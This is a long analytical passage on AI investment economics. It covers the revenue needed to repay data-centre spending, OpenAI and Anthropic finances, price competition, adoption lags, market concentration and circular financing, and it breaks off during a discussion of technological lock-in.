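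David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has published a simpler version of this calculation since 2023. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) takes the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 and doubles it, to leave a 50% margin for the companies that run the data centres and sell the AI. The result, $1.5 trillion, is the revenue that one year's equipment must earn over its lifetime. Cahn's figure for 2023 was $200 billion, and the total since ChatGPT appeared is about $3 trillion.

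Cahn's calculation leaves out the return investors would expect for waiting. If they required 10% a year and the equipment lasted five years, the same $750 billion would need $396 billion of revenue a year, or about $2 trillion over the five years. If companies spent $750 billion on such equipment every year, by the fifth year they would have five batches in use at once and would need about $2 trillion of revenue every year to pay for them.

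### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The two largest independent AI developers take in much less than the $528 billion in the first example. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic took in about $17 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million, though it reported an 11% profit margin on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. At that pace, their combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year, about a fifth of the amount in the example.

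Hyperscalers also earn money from AI by renting chips to other customers and using AI in their own advertising and search. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue 2025* found published figures for the AI market in 2025 that ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, because they measured different things. Sellers' disclosed revenues added up to $100–135 billion. Even such a sum can count money twice, since a dollar that a customer pays Anthropic may become Amazon's revenue when Anthropic rents Amazon's chips. In *The 12x Bet on AI*, Tunguz (2026) estimated in March that hyperscalers were spending $12 on new capacity for each dollar of AI revenue, and that revenue would have to grow fivefold within five years.

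Anthropic's reported loss makes it look less healthy than it is. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of about $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. But about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that lenders can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion.

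The larger risk is how much Anthropic has committed to spend on infrastructure. PYMNTS counts at least $518 billion in commitments, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion.

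OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan. The company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. AWP's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* puts the value of Anthropic's shares in early December at about $1.6 trillion, and some other estimates are higher.

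The price investors pay for a company determines how much profit it must earn to repay them. If they require 10% a year and expect profits to grow at a rate g forever, the company's value equals its yearly profit divided by (10% − g). At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need a profit of $125 billion a year if profits then stayed level, or $75 billion if they then grew by 4% a year. The required profit rises the longer OpenAI takes to reach it.

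### Why their revenues are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell through cloud providers but record these sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) puts that share at $20 out of $100. US accounting rules allow both methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, Anthropic regards itself as the main provider of the service, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider for sales on Microsoft's cloud.

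How revenue is counted matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue for September was about $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion when it tried to match Anthropic's. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through cloud partners in the first half of the year, and pays them about 16% of those sales, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Leaving out the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's quarterly revenue only from $17 billion to about $15.7 billion. These conversions are rough. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* reports that investors who attempted a precise conversion concluded that the companies had not disclosed enough.

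Annualised revenue, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, can also mislead. Anthropic's had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but the company's revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. The higher figure is a fair guide to the near future while a company keeps growing, but it shows only the current rate of sales once growth stops, as OpenAI's did in October and November.

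### The finances of steady progress

On a logarithmic path, investors' returns depend on how fast spending has to grow to keep progress steady. In the earlier ten-point example, a fourfold yearly increase in compute, combined with better algorithms, added 10.8 points a year. Because chips also improve, spending had to grow 2.7-fold each year to provide that compute. The table starts with $100 billion of spending, with an assumed equipment life of five years, a 10% return and a 50% margin.

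| Year | Spending | Points gained | Yearly revenue needed for all equipment in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | 10.8 | $53 billion |
| 2 | $270 billion | 10.8 | $195 billion |
| 3 | $729 billion | 10.8 | $580 billion |
| 4 | $1,968 billion | 10.8 | $1,618 billion |

The gain in year 4 is the same as in year 2, but customers have to add $1,038 billion of yearly spending to pay for it, compared with $142 billion in year 2. Equipment bought in year 4 makes up 64% of the total, so if demand then disappoints, most of the money is in the equipment that has earned the least.

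Revenue has so far grown fast enough. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter, and Anthropic's grew by about 47% in that quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would multiply by 4.7 in a year. But it had grown by more than 140% the quarter before, and OpenAI's growth has since paused.

Developers could also stop increasing their spending. In the ten-point example, capability would eventually rise by 6.5 points a year on a flat budget, mostly through better algorithms. If spending stayed at $100 billion a year, the revenue needed would level off at $264 billion. Steady progress can therefore repay investors if revenue catches up, but anyone who has already signed contracts for several more years of 2.7-fold growth would do badly.

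### Does the spending need human-level AI?

In October 2025, Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. Companies were discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then about $12 billion and Anthropic's about $5 billion. Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to sell existing AI more widely, but that Oracle, Meta and the chip-rental company CoreWeave were spending on a scale only AGI could explain.

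Cahn's argument rested partly on the belief that AI progress had tapered off, but progress has since accelerated. In July 2026 he acknowledged that AI coding had opened a clearer path to revenue, and Anthropic's revenue had by then reached a rumoured $60 billion. But spending had also grown, and he still doubts that investors will recover it. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) lists new abilities in chip design and battery research but calls the building boom unsustainable. He also warns that AI start-ups spend most of their money on chips and have few staff to cut, so they cannot easily wait out a shortage of funding.

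The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that AI can be very valuable without being AGI, by changing how advertising, search, software and social networks work. His argument is good for companies such as Alphabet and Meta, which can earn money from AI without selling it separately, but weaker for CoreWeave, which depends on customers who rent its chips.

Cahn's colleagues at Sequoia have given a different answer. In May 2026, the firm's partners said that an agent which accepts a task, recovers from its failures and keeps going until it finishes is AGI for business purposes (鉅亨網, *AGI時代正式降臨 紅杉資本定義「AI代理經濟」*). The firm dates its arrival to November 2025. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Pat Grady, one of the partners, compares AI with a services market worth $10–20 trillion a year, against $650 billion for software. The $2 trillion of yearly revenue needed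 to support $750 billion of yearly spending would be 10% to 20% of that services market. But if AI does the same work much more cheaply, the market for that work shrinks in dollars. A legal service that now costs $1,000 adds only $100 to AI revenue if competition brings its price down to $100.

AGI might not be enough to repay investors either. sergey's *Will all this AI investment pay off?* lists seven conditions for repayment, including that today's companies create AGI, that investors pick the right companies, that AGI arrives soon enough, and that society lets those companies keep the profits. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, there would be about a 48% chance of all seven holding.

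### Cheap models and price wars

Even an extremely useful model can earn little if several companies sell similar ones. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*. Some customers used the best models only for complex tasks and cheaper ones for everything else, which cut their bills by up to 95%.

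OpenAI responded on July 30 by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens written. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have been better value on OpenAI's own chart. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. Customers' costs for leading American models fell by nearly a quarter between mid-July and August, according to an index cited in Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*.

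After an 80% price cut, customers have to use five times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same, and profit may still fall. If a million tokens had cost $3 to produce, OpenAI would have made $3 on them at the old price of $6 and lost $1.80 at the new price of $1.20, unless it had also found a cheaper way to produce them.

The gap is smaller when measured per task. In tests reported by Realtid, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort gave about the same results, for about the same cost per task, as the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 at its highest effort. But Luna still cost almost twice as much per task as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with similar results.

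Rapid progress makes it harder to escape this competition, because it shortens how long a developer can charge extra for the best model. Anthropic says in its filing that it needs a continuous series of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that a leading model costs $3–5 billion to train and has to earn about $10 billion from inference to recover that, as 董's *顶尖风投a16z* reports. If a rival catches up within four months, the developer has to earn most of the $10 billion before then.

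Price cuts have not yet ruined the developers. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter when it cut Luna's price, and its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. People who described OpenAI's results attributed the pause that followed more to the weak reception of GPT-6.2 than to prices.

### Ageing chips and capacity nobody needs

A chip can work for many years but earn less each year, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If rental prices fell to match, an existing chip's income would drop by about 33% a year. The owner of $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years would then need to earn $469 billion after running costs in the first year, instead of $264 billion every year, and could expect only $95 billion in the fifth. A data centre that was half empty for its first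 two years would probably never make up the loss.

In 2026 chip prices rose after a long fall, which Raghu Raghuram, who advises Andreessen Horowitz, said had almost never happened before. Casado said that buyers had paid for nearly every AI chip before it was made, unlike the cables that telecom companies laid on speculation in the 1990s and left unused. Andreessen Horowitz had just launched a fund for AI infrastructure, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Shortages can also end quickly. Cahn wrote in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* in 2024 that the chip shortage of late 2023 had almost disappeared.

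Data centre buildings may also become outdated sooner than their owners expect. The power that a rack of servers needs is rising from 5–10 kilowatts to 100–150, and Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, expects the next generation of chips to make most existing data centres obsolete. If he is right, a 20-year life for the buildings is too optimistic.

Better algorithms could make even new equipment unnecessary. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund warned of "growing evidence" that AI capabilities may not require as much investment as companies plan, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The effect depends on a race between efficiency and demand:

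capacity needed = tasks × compute per task

If compute per task falls fourfold in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, customers have to run four times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. Even if they ran three times as many, a quarter of the capacity would stand idle.

Horowitz expects the number of tokens that customers use to grow by almost 1,000% a year, or nearly elevenfold. Even if the compute needed for each token fell fourfold, the chips would have to do about 2.7 times as much work. Current shortages support this view. The memory makers said in August that existing orders would take three years of production to fill. But orders reflect what companies expect to need, and they will shrink if those expectations fall.

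### Slow adoption and the delayed payoff

Customers may also take longer to use AI well than chips take to age. Sequoia's partners acknowledge that models gain abilities much faster than businesses adopt them. Ming Lu, an adviser to the investment firm KKR, thinks this gap could last for decades. Lu (2026) writes in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* that investors assume AI will start to raise efficiency across the economy by 2027, although digital technology spread widely over fifty years without the expected gain in productivity.

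In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for years while output per hour grew slowly, a pattern economists call Solow's productivity paradox. Output per hour began to grow much faster only in the mid-1990s.

*The Productivity J-Curve*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that a new general-purpose technology raises productivity only after companies have retrained staff, reorganised work and developed new products. This work is an investment, but statisticians count little of it as output. Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units a year, and that 10 of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10%. If the same 100 workers later make 120 units, measured productivity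 jumps as a result of the earlier redesign. On a chart, productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

The theory is more encouraging for the economy than for the owners of chips. If equipment that lasts five years earns nothing in the first two, its revenue in the last three has to cover the full price plus the return that accrued during the first two. For $1 trillion of equipment, this raises the required revenue from $528 billion a year over five years to $973 billion a year over three. A railway or a fibre cable can still be useful if customers take ten years to arrive, but a chip bought in 2026 will be outdated by then.

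The delay may be shorter than it was with computers, because companies can use AI through the internet without buying machines, and an agent that does a whole task requires less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of one. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. This suggests wide adoption, though $100,000 is a small sum for a company of that size.

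### What productivity figures can show

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect. It multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With a cost saving of roughly 15% on those tasks, total productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

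The method is still useful, but the inputs came from studies of much weaker models. If AI saved 30% of the cost of a fifth of all work, the same multiplication would give an overall saving of 6%. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that studies of individual tasks consistently find large efficiency gains, often 20% or more. Such studies do not show how many tasks AI will change, or what people do with the time they save.

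Figures for the whole economy are also hard to interpret, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody uses it. Growth can therefore be strong before AI has made anyone more productive. Lu cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that investment in computing equipment, software, research and data centres accounted for 39% of American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 28% in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom.

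Productivity figures can miss a real gain from AI because they average over the whole economy. If AI saved 20% of the time on tasks that fill 10% of working hours, it would save 2% of all hours. Spread over four years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary variation could mask. Weak productivity growth would therefore be evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy, but it could not rule out that AI had begun to. Even a clear rise in productivity would not mean that investors had recovered their money, because competition between AI suppliers could pass most of the gain to the businesses that use AI and to their customers.

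## How concentrated the investment in AI is

Concentration is the degree to which a portfolio, market or research field depends on one source of success or failure. The higher it is, the less an investor who doubts one AI company is protected by buying shares in its rivals or in companies from other industries. A few companies may make up much of a share index, many companies may depend on the same outcome, or contracts may tie companies together so closely that one cannot pay its bills unless another does. News reports usually give index weights, which are easy to look up. Dependence on a shared outcome matters more, because investors cannot remove it by buying shares in more companies.

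### Why owning more companies may not help

Investors commonly measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. If a share has a volatility of 40% and an average return of zero, its return will fall between −40% and +40% in about two years out of three. Correlation measures how closely two shares move together. It is 0 for unrelated shares, 1 for shares that always move in step, and negative for shares that tend to move in opposite directions. If a portfolio holds n shares in equal amounts, each with volatility σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, then

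portfolio volatility = σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding shares shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/n but leaves ρ as it was. The table shows the result for shares with 40% volatility.

| Number of holdings | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6% | 21.2% | 34.2% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 18.2% | 33.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 17.9% | 33.5% |

Holding ten companies instead of one cuts volatility almost in half when the correlation between their returns is 0.2, but only from 40% to about 34% when it is 0.7. At the higher correlation, ten companies spread risk only about as well as 1.4 uncorrelated ones would, and adding another 90 hardly reduces volatility further.

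An index's volatility depends much less on its weights than on the correlation between its companies, so large weights are dangerous mainly when the large companies rise and fall together. In a hypothetical index of 500 companies, each company has 40% volatility and a correlation of 0.2 with every other. If the ten largest make up 17% of the index in equal shares, and the others split the rest equally, the index has a volatility of 18.0%. Raising the combined weight of the ten largest to 40% increases that only to 18.5%, while raising the correlation to 0.3 at the original weights increases it to 22.0%.

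AI companies compete, which makes their share prices less correlated. J.P. Morgan estimates that Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips will fall from 85% in 2023 to 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*. Google and Amazon now design chips that cost 30% to 40% less to operate. Someone who owns shares in all three loses little when one takes business from another. But all three need customers to keep buying more AI, so no mix of their shares protects an investor against a fall in demand.

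The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how such a fall would spread. Chipmakers and other suppliers depend on orders from five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and AI developers depend on the capacity those five build. If the five cut spending, investors would have to lower earnings forecasts for all these companies at once. The Bank also warns that technology companies and electricity suppliers have become more closely connected, so lenders may need to revise their assumptions about how the two would move in a crisis. Most AI developers also share another weakness because they use much the same technical approach.

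Software companies could gain if AI disappointed. In early 2026, advances in AI made investors doubt the future of these companies, because AI might replace their products. Businesses that buy AI could also gain if a price war ruined its suppliers. Investors looking for protection may therefore learn more from what would make a company's earnings fall than from its industry.

### When the whole economy takes on the risk

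*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by the economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, explains why diversification can work early in a technology's life and fail later. At first only a few small companies use the technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, those companies lose money while the rest of the economy carries on. An investor can hold a little of each company, so needs almost no extra return for the risk.

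As these companies experiment, everyone learns more about the technology. Good results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt it, which is expensive and hard to reverse. After adoption, any remaining uncertainty about its productivity affects nearly everyone's income. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by buying other shares, so they demand a higher return.

Share prices can then fall even when news about the technology is good. By the earlier formula, a company that earns $1 billion a year, with profits growing by 4% a year, is worth $16.7 billion to investors who require a 10% return. If good news raises expected profit to $1.1 billion but the prospect of wide adoption raises the required return to 11%, the company's value falls to $15.7 billion (1.1/0.07). In Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices rise on the early good news and fall as adoption approaches. Afterwards this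 looks like a bubble, although investors acted reasonably and could not have predicted the fall. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of American railways between 1830 and 1861 and of the internet between 1992 and 2005.

AI has spread through investors' portfolios faster than through the daily work of most businesses. Savers and lenders therefore already share much of the investment risk, even though the economy could still function without AI.

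The risk extends to government bonds, which investors often hold to offset losses on shares. According to the Bank of England, markets expect growth from AI to make public debts easier to bear, so a disappointment could also lower bond prices. In April 2026 the IMF said that repeated supply shocks had already made bonds a less reliable hedge against falling shares.

So far, markets have been less closely connected than this argument might imply. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026 before prices partly recovered. The effects on other markets were limited, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). The Bank of England warned that a more severe shock might spread further.

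### AI's weight in share indexes

J.P. Morgan estimates that the ten largest stocks make up about 40% of the S&P 500, up from 17% in 2015. This measure is based only on size, so it would include a bank or retailer large enough to rank in the top ten and leave out a smaller company that made nothing but AI equipment.

The Bank of England instead counted AI-related companies of every size. On 25 June 2026 they made up about half of the S&P 500's value, compared with about a quarter at the end of 2022. The Bank chose the companies from the holdings of investment funds that specialise in AI. It counted the full value of Alphabet and Amazon, even their advertising and grocery businesses. If the funds bought companies whose shares had already risen, the comparison with 2022 exaggerates the growth. The Bank applied the index's June 2026 membership to every date, so its figure for 2022 doesn't describe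 the index that investors held then.

Other lists of AI companies are shorter. For a chart of share valuations, the Bank used a J.P. Morgan list of 30. In another J.P. Morgan analysis, 42 AI companies account for roughly 65% to 80% of the S&P 500's profits, revenue and investment since ChatGPT's launch. These percentages presumably refer to growth, because 42 companies could hardly earn two thirds of the index's revenue.

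The Bank's figures can show how size and correlation work together. Suppose that every share has 40% volatility, that AI shares have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and that all other pairs have a correlation of 0.2. If each group contains so many companies that their individual risks average out, and AI makes up a share w of the index, then

index volatility = 40% · √(0.7w² + 0.2(1 − w²))

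The index's volatility is 19.2% when AI companies make up a quarter of its value and 22.8% when they make up half. In the second case, they account for about 69% of its variance, the square of volatility. Real correlations change over time and usually rise in a crisis, so correlations measured in a calm period can make a portfolio look safer than it is.

Investing in a worldwide fund only partly reduces exposure to AI. The S&P 500 makes up about half of the value of the world's listed shares, so its AI companies alone account for roughly a quarter of that value. Asian chipmakers such as Samsung add to that. British indexes contain far less AI. The Bank expected the American portion of the world market to grow further as companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public.

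Moving money into other American shares would reduce an investor's dependence on AI but not the risk of overpaying. The Bank compared share prices with companies' average past earnings and with the return on bonds. Even without the 30 AI companies, the extra return that shares seemed to offer over bonds was close to its lowest level since 2007.

J.P. Morgan also points out, as reassurance, that of the other national markets it compared, only India's and Japan's are less concentrated than the American one. This is a good response to the worry that ten companies make up too much of an index. A small country's index might have more than half its value in ten companies and still be fairly safe if they included a food producer, a bank and a drug maker with little in common. The comparison is much less reassuring about shared dependence on AI. An investor who moves money from Nvidia to the South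 Korean market, where Samsung has a large weight, is still exposed to AI because both companies sell to the same data centres.

### Why estimates of bond issuance differ

Hyperscalers are also becoming a large part of the bond market. Most estimates cover investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe.

| What the share refers to | Period | Hyperscalers' share | Estimate |
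|---|---|---|---|
| All outstanding American investment-grade debt | End of 2025 | 3% | Bank of England, July 2026 |
| New American investment-grade bonds | January to early May 2026 | Over 15% | Bank of England, July 2026 |
| New investment-grade bonds worldwide | 2026, up from under 1% in 2024 | 10% | IMF, October 2026, in The Business Times |
| New bonds from investment-grade companies | All of 2026, projected | About 8% | Bank of England, November 2026, in Morningstar |

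The figures differ because 3% is hyperscalers' share of all the bonds that investors still held, including those that companies had sold years before, while 15% is their share of new bonds only. If a fifth of the market were replaced each year and hyperscalers kept selling 15% of the new bonds, their share of the total would rise from 3% to 5.4% after one year and to about 11% after five. A bond fund that tracks the whole market would automatically buy more of their debt each year.

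The worldwide shares are lower than the American one mainly because hyperscalers borrow mostly in dollars. The IMF and the Bank of England may also have used different periods and definitions. The Bank projects that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. If that is 8% of all bond sales by investment-grade companies, the total will be about $3.8 trillion.

Investment-grade figures exclude riskier lending such as high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. By the July report, AI companies had sold 41% of the new American high-yield bonds in 2026, excluding those that replaced old debt. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up only 1% of a leading high-yield index. The Bank also cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

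Most of the hyperscalers are strong borrowers, with credit ratings of AA− or better and low debt for their size, and investors bought their bonds readily. Their ability to repay is therefore less of a concern than that of the weaker borrowers that depend on them for orders and rent.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier, directly or through another company. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that works like this:

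1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.
3. Microsoft provides that capacity with data centres full of Nvidia's chips, so part of Anthropic's payments returns to Nvidia.

The investments cover at most half of what Anthropic promised to spend. The rest has to come from its customers, or from new investors and lenders. If customers pay, the deal is an ordinary way for suppliers to help a fast-growing buyer and share in its success. If they don't, Microsoft loses a cloud customer, Nvidia sells fewer chips, and both own shares that have lost value.

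When a chipmaker invests in its own customers, its sales can be misleading. In a simplified case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit, and it owns $10 billion of shares in the developer. If the developer then fails, the shares become worthless, and the chipmaker has lost $4 billion overall, the cost of making the chips. Until the failure, its sales looked the same as sales to a customer with its own money. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that this circular financing makes it hard to gauge the underlying demand for AI.

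The IMF has examined 14 such deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity (money invested in exchange for shares) and $650 billion of debt, against promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Realtid's *IMF* reports that the equity came mainly from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies, which promised to buy services and chips.

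The $1.4 trillion is therefore a sum of future purchases, most of which have yet to be paid for. If all of the equity and debt went to the companies that made the promises, they would have $950 billion towards their purchases and need another $450 billion. They would also have to repay the $650 billion of debt, so their customers or new investors would have to provide $1.1 trillion, before interest and other costs. Equity from suppliers covers only about a fifth of the promised revenue, so the deals depend far more on lenders and future customers than on suppliers' investments returning to them as revenue.

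According to Vamvakidis and Wu, trouble at one of the funded companies would hurt its suppliers and lenders. Suppliers would expect less revenue, their investments in the company would lose value, and the debt behind the deal would become riskier. Stan (2026) reports that Wu warned of a "triple whammy" in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

The IMF has become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said that equity had funded most of the boom, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF noted that some AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing but thought its effect on financial stability was modest. By October 2026 it wanted regulators to limit borrowing in the AI sector and banks' exposure to it.

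Companies can also depend on each other without exchanging money straight away. Nvidia backs the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, which has led to fears of a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). A guarantee costs the guarantor little unless the other company cannot pay, when it may cost a great deal. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and commitments outside their balance sheets now exceed $4 trillion. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread. Lenders may not know how much they depend on AI if they have lent to a fund that has lent to a data centre.

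### Whether the concentration is dangerous

Finance professors disagree about how much this matters. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls more than 40 of them (*Finance Panel*). In October 2026, it asked whether investment in AI puts the wider economy at risk, and whether the flow of money within the industry adds to that risk. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* includes some of their answers.

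| Panellist | Question | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cochrane, Stanford | Risk to the economy | Disagree | War or a financial crisis, which hits many industries, is a bigger danger |
| Steve Kaplan, Chicago | Risk to the economy | Agree | There is probably a risk, but the expected benefits are very high |
| Loretta Mester, Pennsylvania | Risk to the economy | Agree | Hyperscalers dominate indexes and borrow more, and suppliers fund customers |
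| Darrell Duffie, Stanford | Flow of money within AI | Agree | Feedback between providers and users of funding makes the industry more fragile |
| Campbell Harvey, Duke | Flow of money within AI | Uncertain | Nvidia's lending to customers is small compared with its cash flow |
| Jonathan Parker, MIT | Flow of money within AI | Disagree | Lending by suppliers keeps risk away from banks and pension funds |

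Cochrane compares AI with the internet in 1999, which was also a big bet. His argument is strongest if AI is one industry among many, but AI accounts for half of the S&P 500, which is a lot for one industry. His argument is weaker if the process Pástor and Veronesi describe is well advanced, because AI could then be a source of the economy-wide risk that he considers more serious.

Kaplan agrees with Mester that the risk exists but considers it worth taking. It may be worth taking for society but not for many investors, because competition can pass AI's benefits to users rather than investors. Kaplan's answer also leaves open how much of the risk a pension saver should carry, since even a bet with a high expected return can be too large for someone who will soon need the money.

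On supplier lending, Harvey is thinking of Lucent and Nortel, telecom equipment makers that lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. Nvidia is much stronger financially than Lucent was, so it could survive the failure of a few customers. But its cash flow comes largely from the data-centre boom. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would earn less just as its customers became less able to repay it, so its present cash flow overstates its ability to absorb defaults.

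Parker argues that a supplier that lends to its customers takes losses that would otherwise fall on banks and pension funds. This is true of the $10 billion in the simplified case above, because the chipmaker loses that money before any outside lender loses anything. It is less true of the deals the IMF reviewed, which involved more than twice as much debt as equity. Pension funds also own shares in the suppliers. When Nvidia loses money on a customer, a saver with an S&P 500 fund bears part of the loss, even if no bank fails.

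This evidence best fits Duffie's view that supplier funding makes the industry more fragile. He accepts that it may also be efficient, since a chipmaker may know better than a bank which customers will succeed. Supplier funding can absorb the loss when one customer fails for its own reasons, but it works much less well when many fail together. It may also have allowed customers to order more equipment than outside investors would have paid for.

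## Why research gathers on one technical approach, and what that costs

An investor who spreads money across several AI developers still depends largely on one kind of model. In *The Risks of AI's $344 Billion 'Language Model' Bet*, Olson (2025) pointed out that the four largest technology companies expected to spend $344 billion on AI that year, mostly on data centres for large language models. These models largely rely on one technique, predicting the next token. That shared choice may well be right, but if it is wrong, few alternatives will be ready, because money and researchers tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead.

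### What the leading models have in common

Nearly all leading models are large transformers trained on specialised chips. To process a token, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines their information accordingly. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which these chips do extremely fast. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) lists recent models from five American companies and two Chinese ones, all of them single general-purpose systems.

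Reinforcement learning changes how developers train a transformer, but the network and the chips stay the same. An agent is usually the same model running in a loop with software tools. The world models that Yann LeCun favours differ more because they learn from data about the physical world, but developers can still build them out of transformers and train them on the same chips. If learning from text reached a limit, world models might avoid it, but a shortage of chips would hold back both world models and models trained on text.

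### How a market locks in

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) showed how a market can settle on one technology even if another would have been better. In his model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Each technology improves with use, so every adoption makes it more valuable to later adopters.

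The table gives illustrative payoffs, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + n_A | 7.5 + n_B |
| Prefers B | 7.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

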